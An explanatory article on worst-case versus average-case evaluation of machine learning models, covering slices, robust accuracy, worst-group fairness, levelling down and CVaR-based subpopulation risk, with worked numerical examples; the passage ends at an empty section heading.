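# Worst-case versus average-case evaluation of machine learning models

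## What average and worst-case evaluations measure

A machine learning model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. An average-case evaluation measures the model's mean result over many inputs, for example the share of correct answers. A worst-case evaluation searches for the inputs, or kinds of input, on which the model does worst and measures its performance on them. A model can do very well on one evaluation and badly on the other, and researchers disagree about how much each should count in deciding whether to use a model.

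The distinction between worst-case and average-case evaluation comes from the analysis of algorithms, where it matters because almost any two algorithms for the same job will each outperform the other on some inputs. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, illustrates this with sorting. InsertionSort takes time proportional to n on a list of n items that is already in order, but time proportional to n² in general. MergeSort takes time proportional to n log n regardless of the list's order. Worst-case analysis compares the algorithms by their slowest runs on lists of a given length, and by that standard MergeSort is better. Average-case analysis fixes a probability distribution over lists and compares expected running times. A short proof can settle either comparison for sorting algorithms, but trained models mostly have to be tested, so the results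 depend heavily on which inputs the testers chose.

### The terms, with an example

Suppose a group of hospitals is considering a model that takes an X-ray and reports whether a bone is broken. Suppose also that testers run the model on 10,000 X-rays for which specialists have already established the right answer, and it gets 9,400 right, or 94%.

Such a test can form part of an **audit**, a structured check of a model against a stated claim or requirement. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, who work for the organisation under audit; external auditors, whom it hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. The test depends on the claim at least as much as on the auditor. "The model is right at least 90% of the time" and "there is no common kind of X-ray on which the model is right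 less than 80% of the time" are both reasonable claims, but the 94% is relevant only to the first.

The **input distribution** is the population of inputs, with their frequencies, to which a score is supposed to apply. Here it might be all the X-rays that these hospitals will take next year. The **average score** is the mean result over inputs drawn from that distribution. The 94% is an estimate of the average score, and it is a good estimate only if the 10,000 test X-rays resemble next year's. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when there is only weak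 evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy.

A **region** is any set of inputs that an auditor can specify. It may be as small as one X-ray and all its slightly brighter and darker versions. A **slice** is a region whose members share a property that someone can describe, such as "X-rays from portable machines". A **group** is a slice defined by an attribute that auditors choose before the test, such as the patient's sex.

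Now suppose that 500 of the 10,000 X-rays came from portable machines, and that the model got 200 of those right, for an accuracy of 40%. On the other 9,500 it got 9,200 right, or 96.8%. Half of its 600 errors therefore fall on 5% of the cases. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average error exceeds that of the whole population by more than a set margin, and whose members are coherent enough for a person to interpret. The portable X-rays would meet this definition.

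The **prevalence** of a region is its share of the input distribution. The portable X-rays make up 5% of the test, so their prevalence is 5% if the test mirrors actual use. Often it does not, because people who build tests tend to collect hard cases on purpose. The checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to call what they measure an "observed rate", reserve "probability" for calibrated estimates, and calibrate test rates against real-world prevalence.

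**Severity** is how bad a failure is, and writers on evaluation measure it in different ways. One measure is consequence. A missed hip fracture, for example, does more damage than a false alarm that takes up two minutes of a radiologist's time. Another measure is the error rate within a region, which is 60% for the portable X-rays. In research on deliberate attacks, severity often refers to how little an attacker has to change. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, count a failure as more severe when a smaller change to the input causes it, and they distinguish severity from coverage, which is how widely such failures occur. The same failure can be severe by one measure and mild by another, so the term is of little use unless the writer specifies the measure. Lawmakers usually mean consequence. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination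 of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), which is one reason to report prevalence and consequence together.

The hospitals could receive either of two reports on the same test.

| | Report of the single score | Report that includes the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94% of 10,000 X-rays | 94% of 10,000 X-rays |
| Where errors concentrate | not given | X-rays from portable machines |
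| Prevalence of the slice | not given | 5% (500 X-rays) |
| Error rate in the slice | not given | 60% (300 errors) |
| Error rate elsewhere | not given | 3.2% (300 errors) |
| Consequence of an error in the slice | not given | usually a missed fracture; the patient goes without treatment |

Nothing in the left-hand column is false. But it fits this model and a model that is right 94% of the time on every kind of X-ray equally well, and the hospitals would want to treat those two models differently. With the right-hand column they can send portable X-rays to a radiologist and use the model for the rest. They can also work out what would happen if their mix of patients changed. Overall accuracy is a weighted average, in which each region counts according to its prevalence:

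overall accuracy = 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 96.8% = 94%

If portable machines produced 30% of the X-rays and the model's accuracy on each kind of X-ray stayed the same, its overall accuracy would drop to about 80%.

The same formula explains why a failing slice is easy to overlook, since a slice with 5% of the cases gets only 5% of the weight. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to a further weakness of some averages. If an auditor averages a model's predicted risk minus the actual outcome, predictions that are too high for some patients can cancel predictions that are too low for others, leaving an average error near zero. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, because every wrong answer lowers it.

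The fuller report takes more work to produce. Somebody had to think of treating portable machines as a separate slice, or search for a slice that nobody had thought of, and then check that the pattern was not a fluke. Modenesi and colleagues also want an audit to report which regions have too little data to test, so that readers do not mistake the lack of a result for a good result.

### Worst case over what?

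A worst-case result is the lowest result in a set chosen by the evaluator, so it has no meaning until that set is specified. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this for attacks on language models by requiring the evaluator to specify the possible inputs and outputs and the family of allowed attacks before evaluating worst-case risk. Machine learning research mostly uses four kinds of set.

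The set may consist of **single inputs**. If answers are simply right or wrong, the worst result is uninformative, because it is a wrong answer for the fracture model and for every other model that has made a mistake. The worst single input is informative when some errors are more serious than others, or when the requirement is that some failure should never happen.

A worst-case evaluation may search over **small changes to an input**. For example, an auditor takes one X-ray and checks whether any alteration within a fixed limit, the perturbation budget, makes the model change a right answer to a wrong one. The altered input is written x + δ, where x is the original input and the size of δ is at most ε. The standard summary is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every allowed change, or in practice under every attack that the testers tried.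 Robust accuracy takes the worst case around each input and then averages over inputs. Jung and Szyller object to this averaging because a robust accuracy of 90% measures how a defence holds up on typical data, not on the inputs that are easiest to attack.

The set may consist of **groups**, and the worst case is then the lowest accuracy on any group. This depends on how the evaluator divides the people or inputs. The fracture model's worst accuracy is 40% when cases are split by type of machine, but it might be 93% when they are split by the patient's sex, if men and women have portable X-rays about equally often. Finer divisions tend to give lower figures, each based on fewer cases, until each group is a single input and the worst accuracy is zero. A worst-case figure can also include an average. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under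 Subpopulation Shift* (2026) splits the test cases by a yes-or-no attribute and by the correct answer, which gives four groups, and takes the lowest group accuracy. It repeats this for each attribute and reports the mean of those minimums.

The set may also consist of **shifted distributions**, which are whole populations that the model might be used on. Each has its own average score, and the worst case is the lowest of these averages. If the hospitals expect portable X-rays to make up between 5% and 30% of the total, the fracture model's worst case is the 80% calculated above. If they allow for a ward that uses only portable X-rays, it is 40%, the same as the worst-group figure. The set is harder to specify when nobody knows how the population will change. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) defines a worst-case risk for when the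 training data do not contain enough information to compute the usual one, and works it out for linear models.

Adding members to any of these sets can lower the worst-case score but never raise it. The score therefore depends on both the model and the set, and a low score may only mean that the evaluator defined the set broadly.

### The case for each

The argument for averages begins with what people usually want to know. A hospital that plans its staffing needs the expected number of errors in the next 10,000 X-rays, and the average score supplies it, provided that the population is the one stated. It is also cheap to estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error of a score s on n questions is then √(s(1 − s)/n). With 9,400 right out of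 10,000 this comes to 0.24 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.5% to 94.5%. A test of just 1,000 X-rays would still pin the average down to within 1.5 points either way. It would contain only about 50 portable X-rays, though, and the interval for that slice would stretch some 14 points in each direction. (All of this assumes independent cases. When questions come in related batches, like several X-rays of one patient, Miller's correction usually widens the interval.)

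Averages also make models easy to compare. Two models that answer the same questions tend to do worse on the same ones, and Miller shows that analysing the difference question by question removes much of the noise. *Position* (2026) criticises how researchers claim to have the best model, but accepts that choosing the model with the highest average is reasonable for many applications.

Worst-case figures can mislead. The best-known example in the theory of algorithms is the simplex method for linear programming, a standard kind of optimisation problem. It takes exponential time on contrived inputs but is fast in practice. Roughgarden points out that anyone who took worst-case analysis at face value would choose the ellipsoid method, which cannot compete with the simplex method in practice. He describes the implicit assumption as Murphy's Law, that whatever can go wrong will, and considers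 it a rather paranoid way to think about data, except in security.

The argument for worst-case reporting is easiest to make for security, which he treats as an exception. If an attacker is choosing inputs to make a model fail, you learn very little from how often those inputs occur in ordinary use, because the attacker will send the rare ones repeatedly. A changing population creates a milder version of the same problem. Roughgarden's companion chapter, *Distributional Analysis* (2020), recommends average-case methods where people understand the input distribution well, for example from plentiful recent data, and warns that guarantees which depend on a particular distribution may not hold when that assumption fails.

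Harm may also be concentrated without an attack or a change in conditions. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) notes that overall accuracy is a weighted average dominated by the largest groups. It encourages researchers to report the worst group's result alongside it, since an error is most likely to hurt that group. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when losses have a long tail, so that a few rare outcomes account for most of the damage, the mean does not summarise what matters. It draws a comparison with nuclear regulators, who do not judge a reactor by its expected outcome.

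Whether the average or the worst-slice score picks the better model depends partly on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the hospitals can also buy a second model that is right on 93% of X-rays of every kind. The first model wins on average score, 94% to 93%, and the second wins on worst slice, 93% to 40%. If all errors are equally harmful and the mix of X-rays stays the same, buying the second model means 100 more wrong readings in every 10,000, a loss that the worst-slice ranking doesn't show. But in those 10,000 readings, the first model makes 300 errors on portable X-rays and 300 on the rest, while the second makes 35 and 665. If an error on a portable X-ray does at least about 1.4 times as much harm as an error elsewhere, the second model does less harm in total. This calculation is itself an average, weighted by harm, but it requires separate error rates for portable and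 other X-rays, which the single average score doesn't provide.

Some positions fall between the two. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) regard the average case as accurate but brittle and the worst case as robust but too conservative. They propose that a model should withstand most small changes to an input rather than all of them. European law leans towards requiring both kinds of report. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for a high-risk AI system must state its level of accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance on the specific groups of people it is intended for, though the article does not specify when reporting group performance is appropriate.

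## How accuracy, robustness and fairness evaluations differ

Evaluations of accuracy, robustness and fairness can all use the same model and test set. They differ in where they take a mean and where they take a maximum or minimum, and in what the evaluator has to know besides the model's outputs.

### The formulas

Suppose that a test has n cases, and that case i consists of an input xᵢ and its correct label yᵢ. The model's output is h(xᵢ). The expression 1[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ] equals 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and accuracy is the mean of these ones and zeros:

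accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

For robust accuracy, the worst result within the perturbation budget ε replaces the single result for each input:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ (minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[h(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ])

The allowed changes include no change at all, so robust accuracy can never be higher than accuracy.

For worst-group accuracy, the mean comes first and the minimum second. If aₖ is the accuracy on group k, then

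worst-group accuracy = minimum over k of aₖ

The fairness gap is a maximum over pairs of groups. If rₖ is the rate that the evaluator has chosen to compare, such as group k's error rate or approval rate, then

fairness gap = maximum over j and k of (rⱼ − rₖ)

The order of these steps determines which failures barely affect a score. Robust accuracy averages over all examples at the end, so it changes little when every attack succeeds on a small group. Worst-group accuracy and the fairness gap average within each group at the start, so they change little when the model fails on a small part of a large group.

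Individual fairness is the idea that a model should treat similar people similarly. The usual definition, which comes from Dwork and colleagues and which Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, take as their starting point, requires that for every pair of people x and x′

D(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between two people in the respects that should matter to the decision, D is the distance between their outcomes, and L is a constant. Because the formula does not average over pairs, a model fails if even one pair of similar people has very different outcomes.

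### What each evaluation requires

| Evaluation | Calculation | Correct labels? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | mean over inputs | yes | nothing |
| Robust accuracy | mean over inputs of the worst result near each one | yes | a perturbation budget |
| Worst-group accuracy | minimum of group means | yes | group membership |
| Gap in error rates | maximum difference between group means | yes | group membership |
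| Gap in approval rates | maximum difference between group means | no | group membership |
| Individual fairness | worst pair | no | a measure of similarity |

To set a perturbation budget, the evaluator has to choose a number and be confident that no change within that budget alters the correct answer. The similarity measure needed to evaluate individual fairness is harder to supply. Yurochkin and colleagues note that researchers long dismissed individual fairness as impractical because, for many tasks, there was no agreed measure of similarity.

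Measures that don't need correct labels are useful when those labels arrive late or never. A lender can compare approval rates on the day it makes its decisions, but it takes years to learn who repays and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) uses a measure of this kind, defining the fairness gap as the largest difference between any two groups in the model's mean output. It keeps the sign of each difference so that the audit identifies which group the model favours.

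A useless model can get a perfect score on some fairness measures. A model that approves everybody, nobody or a random third of each group has no gap in approval rates. A model that gives everyone the same answer also satisfies the formula for individual fairness. Some fairness measures avoid this by using labels. Equal opportunity, for example, compares groups by recall, the share of truly positive cases (such as patients who do have cancer) that the model identifies.

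### Choosing among three models

Suppose a developer has to choose among three models. One group makes up 90% of the people the chosen model will serve, and another makes up the remaining 10%. All the figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, larger group | 97% | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy, smaller group | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 89.8% | 75% |
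| Worst-group accuracy | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Fairness gap in accuracy | 20 points | 2 points | 0 points |
| Robust accuracy | 40% | 55% | 60% |

Model A has the best average accuracy, B the best worst-group accuracy and C the smallest gap between groups. In every 10,000 people, A makes 500 errors, 230 of them on the 1,000 people in the smaller group. B makes 1,020 errors, 120 of them in the smaller group. Choosing B over A means 110 fewer errors in the smaller group and 630 more in the larger one. As with the two fracture models, whether that is a good trade depends partly on how much harm each error does. It also depends on whether the smaller group has a special claim to protection. C makes 2,500 errors, 250 of them in the smaller group, so it is worse than A and B for both groups.

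C's only real advantage is its robust accuracy. If attackers alter a random share of the inputs and always find the most damaging change, A makes the fewest errors when that share is below about 26%, B when it is between about 26% and 75%, and C when it is higher. A developer who expects attacks on nearly every input, as in some security applications, could reasonably choose C. The absence of a gap between its groups is a much weaker reason to choose it.

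### Levelling down

Philosophers call the problem with C the levelling-down objection, which targets the view that equality is valuable for its own sake. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the objection to Derek Parfit, among others, and summarises it as the claim that reducing inequality is not desirable if it means lowering the better-off group to the level of the worse-off one.

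Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods can narrow a gap between groups by making results worse for the better-off group without helping the other. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. The developers first change some of its least confident "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, and the developers stop when any further change would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remains, they can close it by changing some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk". This improves the fairness measure, but it leaves more white patients without follow-up and doesn't help any Black patients.

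This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers usually want the smallest gap they can get for the least loss of accuracy, and changing the predictions the model is least confident about loses the least accuracy, since many of those are wrong anyway. Both groups have such predictions, so raising recall a little for the worse-off group and lowering it a little for the better-off group loses less accuracy than closing the whole gap by raising the worse-off group's recall. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both the gap narrowed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, where most fairness methods reduced the gap in recall by lowering average recall for every group. A report that gives only the gap does not show whether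 either group's rate fell.

To test whether the losses were necessary, Mittelstadt and colleagues set a minimum rate that every group had to reach, instead of aiming for a small gap between groups. On a standard dataset about adults' incomes, the rate of positive predictions for women rose to match the rate for men, which did not have to fall. Overall accuracy was lower than with the gap-based method at the same level of equality. These results come from the training data, because test data would have added noise. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a compromise that keeps equality as a goal but adds a baseline for each group, which also rules out levelling down.

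The objection is more to making a smaller gap the goal than to measuring the gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider gaps, such as A's 20 points, a helpful warning that a system may be harming groups in different ways. They also accept that levelling down is sometimes justified outside machine learning. When a lawsuit tried to stop Benton County, Oregon, from extending marriage to same-sex couples, the county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled the law, and supporters of same-sex marriage welcomed the move. But Mittelstadt and colleagues think that such reasons rarely apply to a classifier, since diagnosing one patient's cancer does not prevent another patient from being diagnosed.

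The argument changes when one person's gain is another's loss. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) studies models that allocate a scarce resource, comparing the share of each group that both qualifies for the resource and receives it. It proves that, outside degenerate cases, the allocation that is best for the worst-off group makes these shares equal. If one group had a larger share, the allocator could move some of the resource to the worst-off group and raise the lowest share. Under scarcity, a gap between groups can therefore show that the worst-off group could be helped more.

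Levelling down also happens in deployed systems. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to make the audience that sees a housing advertisement resemble the audience eligible to see it. The settlement's measure of disparity is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two audiences' shares of each group, so it needs no correct labels. If the eligible audience is half men and half women but 60% of the showings go to women, the measure is 0.1. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction reduced the disparity, but the corrected advertisements reached fewer people for the same money. This loss was avoidable. When the researchers split the budget themselves, every group saw more of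 the advertisements than under Meta's correction.

### Maximising the worst group's result

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of minimax fairness that minimises the highest group error rate, which is the same as maximising worst-group accuracy. Minimax fairness does not consider the gap between groups.

The main argument for the minimax model is a short proof. If a model has the same error rate g on every group, its highest group error rate is g. The minimax model has the lowest possible highest error rate, so none of its groups can have an error rate above g. Every group therefore does at least as well under the minimax model as under the equal-error model, and if any group does better, the equal-error model achieves equality only by adding errors that help no group. In the example, C has an error rate of 25% on both groups, and B has 10% and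 12%. The proof covers only the error rates that the evaluator compares, so it does not affect C's advantage in robust accuracy.

To find such a model, Diana and colleagues set up a repeated game. In each round, a "learner" trains the model that minimises a weighted sum of the groups' error rates, and a "regulator" then increases each group's weight according to how badly the model did on that group. The final model makes each prediction with one of the trained models, chosen at random. With K groups, (ln K)/(2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the worst-group error within ε of the best possible. For two groups and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds. The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round, which is realistic for linear regression but not for most classifiers.

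The majority may lose a great deal for a small gain elsewhere, as with the 630 extra errors under B. Diana and colleagues therefore also offer a relaxed version that minimises the overall error rate while keeping every group's error rate below a chosen cap. This makes the trade-off explicit, but someone has to choose the cap. If the developer in the example sets it at 25%, all three models qualify and A has the lowest overall error rate, but at 20% only B qualifies.

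Another weakness is that, with three or more groups, many models may share the same worst-group error but treat the other groups very differently. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) chooses among those models by minimising the second-highest group error. The size of the smallest group also limits how well a worst-group result on the training data carries over to new people.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares two goals, improving the worst group's result and narrowing the gap between groups, when a decision-maker accepts or rejects people by a threshold. It shows that giving more weight to the worst group's result never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but giving more weight to narrowing the gap can mean accepting fewer people from the better-off group.

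### Unequal robustness

Robust accuracy can also differ between groups, and between the classes a model has to tell apart. C's 60%, for example, could be 64% for the larger group and 24% for the smaller one. Adversarial training, the main method for making models robust, adds altered inputs to the training data and tends to widen these differences. *FERD* (2025) describes models that become highly robust for some classes while others stay vulnerable. Conversely, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), some fairness methods move the model's decision boundary closer to the training examples, which can make the groups they were meant to help easier to attack.

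Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, measured how robustness differs between classes in 22 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. They scored each image using a proven lower bound on how large a change must be to alter the model's prediction, gave zero to images the model gets wrong, and averaged the scores by class. Of the 17 models that sort small photographs into ten classes, 13 were weakest on "cat" and the other four on "dog", which suggests that the cause lies more in the pictures than in the training method. Two of the five models for a larger dataset with 1,000 classes scored zero on at least one class, which could reflect inaccuracy on that class as well as weakness to attack.

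Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models are more unequal. This holds for the difference between a model's best and worst classes, but their figures for inequality relative to the mean show a different pattern. Among the 17 models, the one with the highest average score (0.526) has the lowest relative inequality, and the one with the highest relative inequality averages 0.126.

Their results also include a real counterpart to C. The model with the smallest gap between classes, 0.11, scores at most 0.158 on any class, while the model with the largest gap, 0.43, scores at least 0.218 on every class. Choosing the model with the smallest gap would therefore mean choosing the one that scores lower on all ten classes. But the two models have nearly the same robust accuracy under actual attacks, 73.7% and 72.9%, so much of the difference in score may come from how confident the models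 are.

Obvious changes to an input, not only subtle ones, can affect groups unequally. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested seven models that estimate age from faces and found that visible changes to a person's appearance affected the results more for female than for male subjects.

### A fairness audit that works like an attack

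Yurochkin and colleagues connect fairness and robustness more directly, by turning a fairness audit into a search for damaging changes. Their model is the correspondence study, in which researchers send employers identical CVs under names common in different ethnic groups and compare the responses. An auditor can do the same to a CV-screening model, but changing names tests only the differences that the auditor thought of. Yurochkin and colleagues search instead over every hypothetical dataset close to the real one:

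maximum over P with W(P, Pₙ) ≤ ε of the mean loss of h on P

Pₙ is the real audit data, P is a hypothetical dataset, and the loss measures how wrong the model is. W is the distance between the two datasets, based on how far the members of one must move to match the other. The auditor defines this distance so that changing a sensitive attribute, such as gender, adds almost nothing, changing anything relevant to the decision adds a lot, and changing the correct label is impossible. The limit ε on W therefore keeps the search among people who are comparable to the real ones. If the search finds a dataset with a much higher mean loss, the model performs much worse on people who differ from the real ones mainly in ways that should not matter.

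For each real person, the algorithm looks for the altered version that maximises the model's loss minus a penalty, which is λ times the squared distance from the original. It raises λ if the average squared distance exceeds ε, lowers λ if the average falls below ε, and repeats the search until λ settles. The auditor can see from these altered versions where the model fails, sometimes in places that the audit data do not cover.

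This procedure closely resembles standard algorithms for attacking image classifiers. Unlike in the formula for robust accuracy, the budget covers the whole dataset, so the search can move a few people far and leave the rest unchanged. The audit also differs from Dwork's definition of individual fairness. It needs correct labels, because it measures how wrong the model is and not only how differently it treats two people, and it detects unfairness only when the effect on the mean loss is large enough. The result depends on the cost of movement, which an expert has to specify or the auditor has to learn from data.

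### How stable is a worst-neighbour score?

A simpler way to check individual fairness is to compare each person's prediction with those of the most similar people in the dataset. This requires no correct labels, but the result depends on who counts as similar. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, August 2026) examined how much the results of such audits change when the data shift slightly but the model's predictions stay the same.

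Maity trained a logistic regression model on each of three common datasets, on income, bank marketing and criminal reoffending. Each person's score summarised how closely the model's prediction for them agreed with its predictions for their ten nearest neighbours. Maity tested four ways of combining the ten comparisons: the mean, the median, a 20% trimmed mean (which discards the most extreme values) and the worst value. For each, Maity moved everyone's data by small random amounts, found the neighbours again and recalculated the scores, averaging the results over 30 trials.

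Scores based on the worst neighbour changed more than those based on the median or trimmed mean on all three datasets, and the plain mean fell in between. The worst-neighbour score was less stable than the mean because, if agreement runs from 0 to 1, replacing one neighbour out of ten can move it from 1 to 0 but can change the mean by at most 0.1. This does not explain why the median changed less than the mean, since the same replacement can move the median by 0.5. Presumably most people's neighbours received similar predictions, so replacing one rarely affected the middle values.

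Maity also proves that if nobody's data move by more than ε, a person's neighbours cannot change as long as the nearest outsider was originally more than 4ε further away than the furthest neighbour. The distance between two people changes by at most 2ε, so a neighbour can move at most 2ε further away while an outsider moves at most 2ε closer. An auditor can check for the 4ε margin before relying on a worst-neighbour score.

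A stable score can still miss unfairness. If a model approves a loan applicant and six of her ten nearest neighbours but rejects the other four, her median agreement is 1, the maximum. Her worst-neighbour score is 0, which correctly reflects that the model treated a similar applicant very differently.

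## What theory says an average reveals about the worst case

An average error rate limits how high a model's error rate can be on any one group. The limit becomes looser as the group gets smaller, and a short derivation shows the group size at which it stops being informative.

### The m/a limit

Let m be a model's average error rate, and take a group with prevalence a. If the model's error rate is e on that group and r on everyone else, then

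m = a × e + (1 − a) × r

Since r cannot be below zero, a × e cannot be larger than m. Therefore

e ≤ m/a

The fracture model has an average error of 6%. On a group that makes up a fifth of the X-rays, its error rate can be at most 0.06/0.2, or 30%. For a group that makes up 5% of the X-rays, the same calculation gives 120%, so the model could be wrong on every one. The 60% error rate on portable X-rays is consistent with an average score of 94%.

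No tighter limit is possible for a given average error, because a model that makes all its errors inside the group reaches this one. A model with the same average could also make no errors in that group. The limit falls in proportion to the average error. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% on every group that makes up 1% of cases, a developer needs an average error of 0.1% or less.

The derivation works for any loss that is never negative, such as the harm an error causes. It fails for signed errors because positive and negative values can cancel, as in the averages that Modenesi and colleagues criticise.

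### The worst set of cases

When every answer is either right or wrong, a model's error rate on its worst tenth of cases, whichever cases those turn out to be, adds no information to its average error rate. The worst tenth includes correct answers only if there are too few errors to fill it. The fracture model's error rate on its worst tenth is therefore 60%, as it is for every other model with 94% accuracy. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that if the average error rate is m, the error rate on the worst fraction a is exactly m/a, or 100% if m/a is larger than 1. No model can therefore beat the one with the best average by this measure.

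In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) found that worst-case error ranks models in the same order as average error, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%. Their worst case is set by an imagined adversary who gives some cases more weight and others less, within a limit on how far the reweighted data may depart from the original. They attribute the result partly to right-or-wrong scoring and partly to the adversary having too much freedom, and they recommend making assumptions about how a population is likely to change. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) similarly note in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the set of people it misclassified.

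When the loss is graded, such as the size of the error in a predicted drug dose, two models with the same mean loss can do very differently on their worst tenths. Randomisation can also change the error rate on the worst tenth without changing the average. Zhai and colleagues imagine five models, each 90% accurate, no two of which get the same case wrong. Each model has an error rate of 100% on its own worst tenth. If a system picks one of the five at random for each case, no case has more than a one-in-five chance of an error, and the error rate on the worst tenth falls to 20%. The system still has an average error rate of 10%, but it spreads the risk over half of the cases.

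### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Li, Namkoong and Xia, in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, restrict how the adversary may choose. The evaluator first selects some attributes, written Z, such as the patient's age or the type of X-ray machine. The adversary may select cases only by their values of Z, and so has to take right answers along with wrong ones. If μ(Z) is the model's mean loss on cases with attributes Z, the worst-case score is

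W(α) = the highest mean of μ(Z) over all subpopulations that make up at least a fraction α of the data

Let Z be the type of machine in the fracture example. Then μ(Z) is 60% for portable machines and about 3.2% for the others. With α at 5%, the worst subpopulation is the portable X-rays, and W is 60%. If α rises to 20%, the worst subpopulation has to include three other X-rays for every portable one, and W falls to about 17%, below the m/a limit of 30% for a group of that size.

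Much depends on the choice of Z. If Z includes the whole input and its correct label, the adversary can again pick out the errors one by one. If Z is only the patient's sex, W may not reflect a problem that affects only older women.

Analysts of investment risk call this kind of score **conditional value at risk**, or CVaR. It is the mean loss in the worst fraction α of cases, and Li and colleagues apply it to μ(Z) instead of to individual losses. They compute it with a standard formula:

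W(α) = minimum over η of [η + (1/α) × mean of max(μ(Z) − η, 0)]

Here η is a threshold, best set to the loss at the edge of the worst fraction α. In the example with α at 20%, η is 3.16%. The mean excess over η is 0.05 × (60% − 3.16%), or 2.84%, so W is 3.16% + 2.84%/0.2, which is about 17.4%. With this formula, we only need to find one number instead of searching over infinitely many subpopulations.

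An evaluator with no particular α in mind can instead set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α that keeps the worst-case loss within it. If the hospitals will accept an error rate of 20%, the smallest α for the fracture model is about 17%. Every subpopulation at least that large, chosen by type of machine, has an error rate of at most 20%.

When Z has only two values, the evaluator can estimate μ(Z) by counting. When Z combines age, place and date, hardly any two cases share the same values, and the evaluator sees only whether the model was right on each case. Li and colleagues therefore estimate W in two stages. The evaluator first splits the test data into two parts and trains a second model on one part to predict the loss from Z. The evaluator then applies this second model to the other part and puts the predicted losses into the CVaR formula. The evaluator repeats both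 stages with the parts swapped and averages the two results. Using the observed losses instead of the predicted ones would bring back the uninformative worst set.

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from one split differs from the true W(α) by at most

(CB/α) × [√r + √(log(1/δ)/n₁) + √(log(2/δ)/n₂)] + b/α

C is a constant, B is the largest possible loss, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two parts. The term r reflects the complexity of the second model, and for simple kinds of model it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n₁. The term b is the error that would remain with unlimited data because the chosen kind of model cannot represent μ(Z) exactly. Quadrupling the data roughly halves the sampling part of the bound, while halving α doubles the whole bound. Li and colleagues suspect that no method can avoid this difficulty with small subpopulations.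 For large neural networks, r may be too big for the bound to be useful, so a second theorem replaces r with a term based on the second model's error on held-out data, but the resulting bound converges more slowly.

The method was tested on data from 4,788 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between people. A simple linear model did about as well as more complex ones, even on small subpopulations. But every model's error on the worst 5% was about six times its average error.

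Their other test compared four models that classify land use from satellite images, all about 60% accurate on images from 2002 to 2013. One model had the lowest average loss, and another, built on the image model CLIP, had the lowest loss on its worst subpopulation. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was the most accurate, at 56% against 51% to 53% for the others. In Africa, where all four did worst, it reached 38% against 31% to 33%. The result is encouraging, but the test was not blind, since earlier work had already shown that this kind of model performs well when conditions change.

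### Between the mean and the maximum

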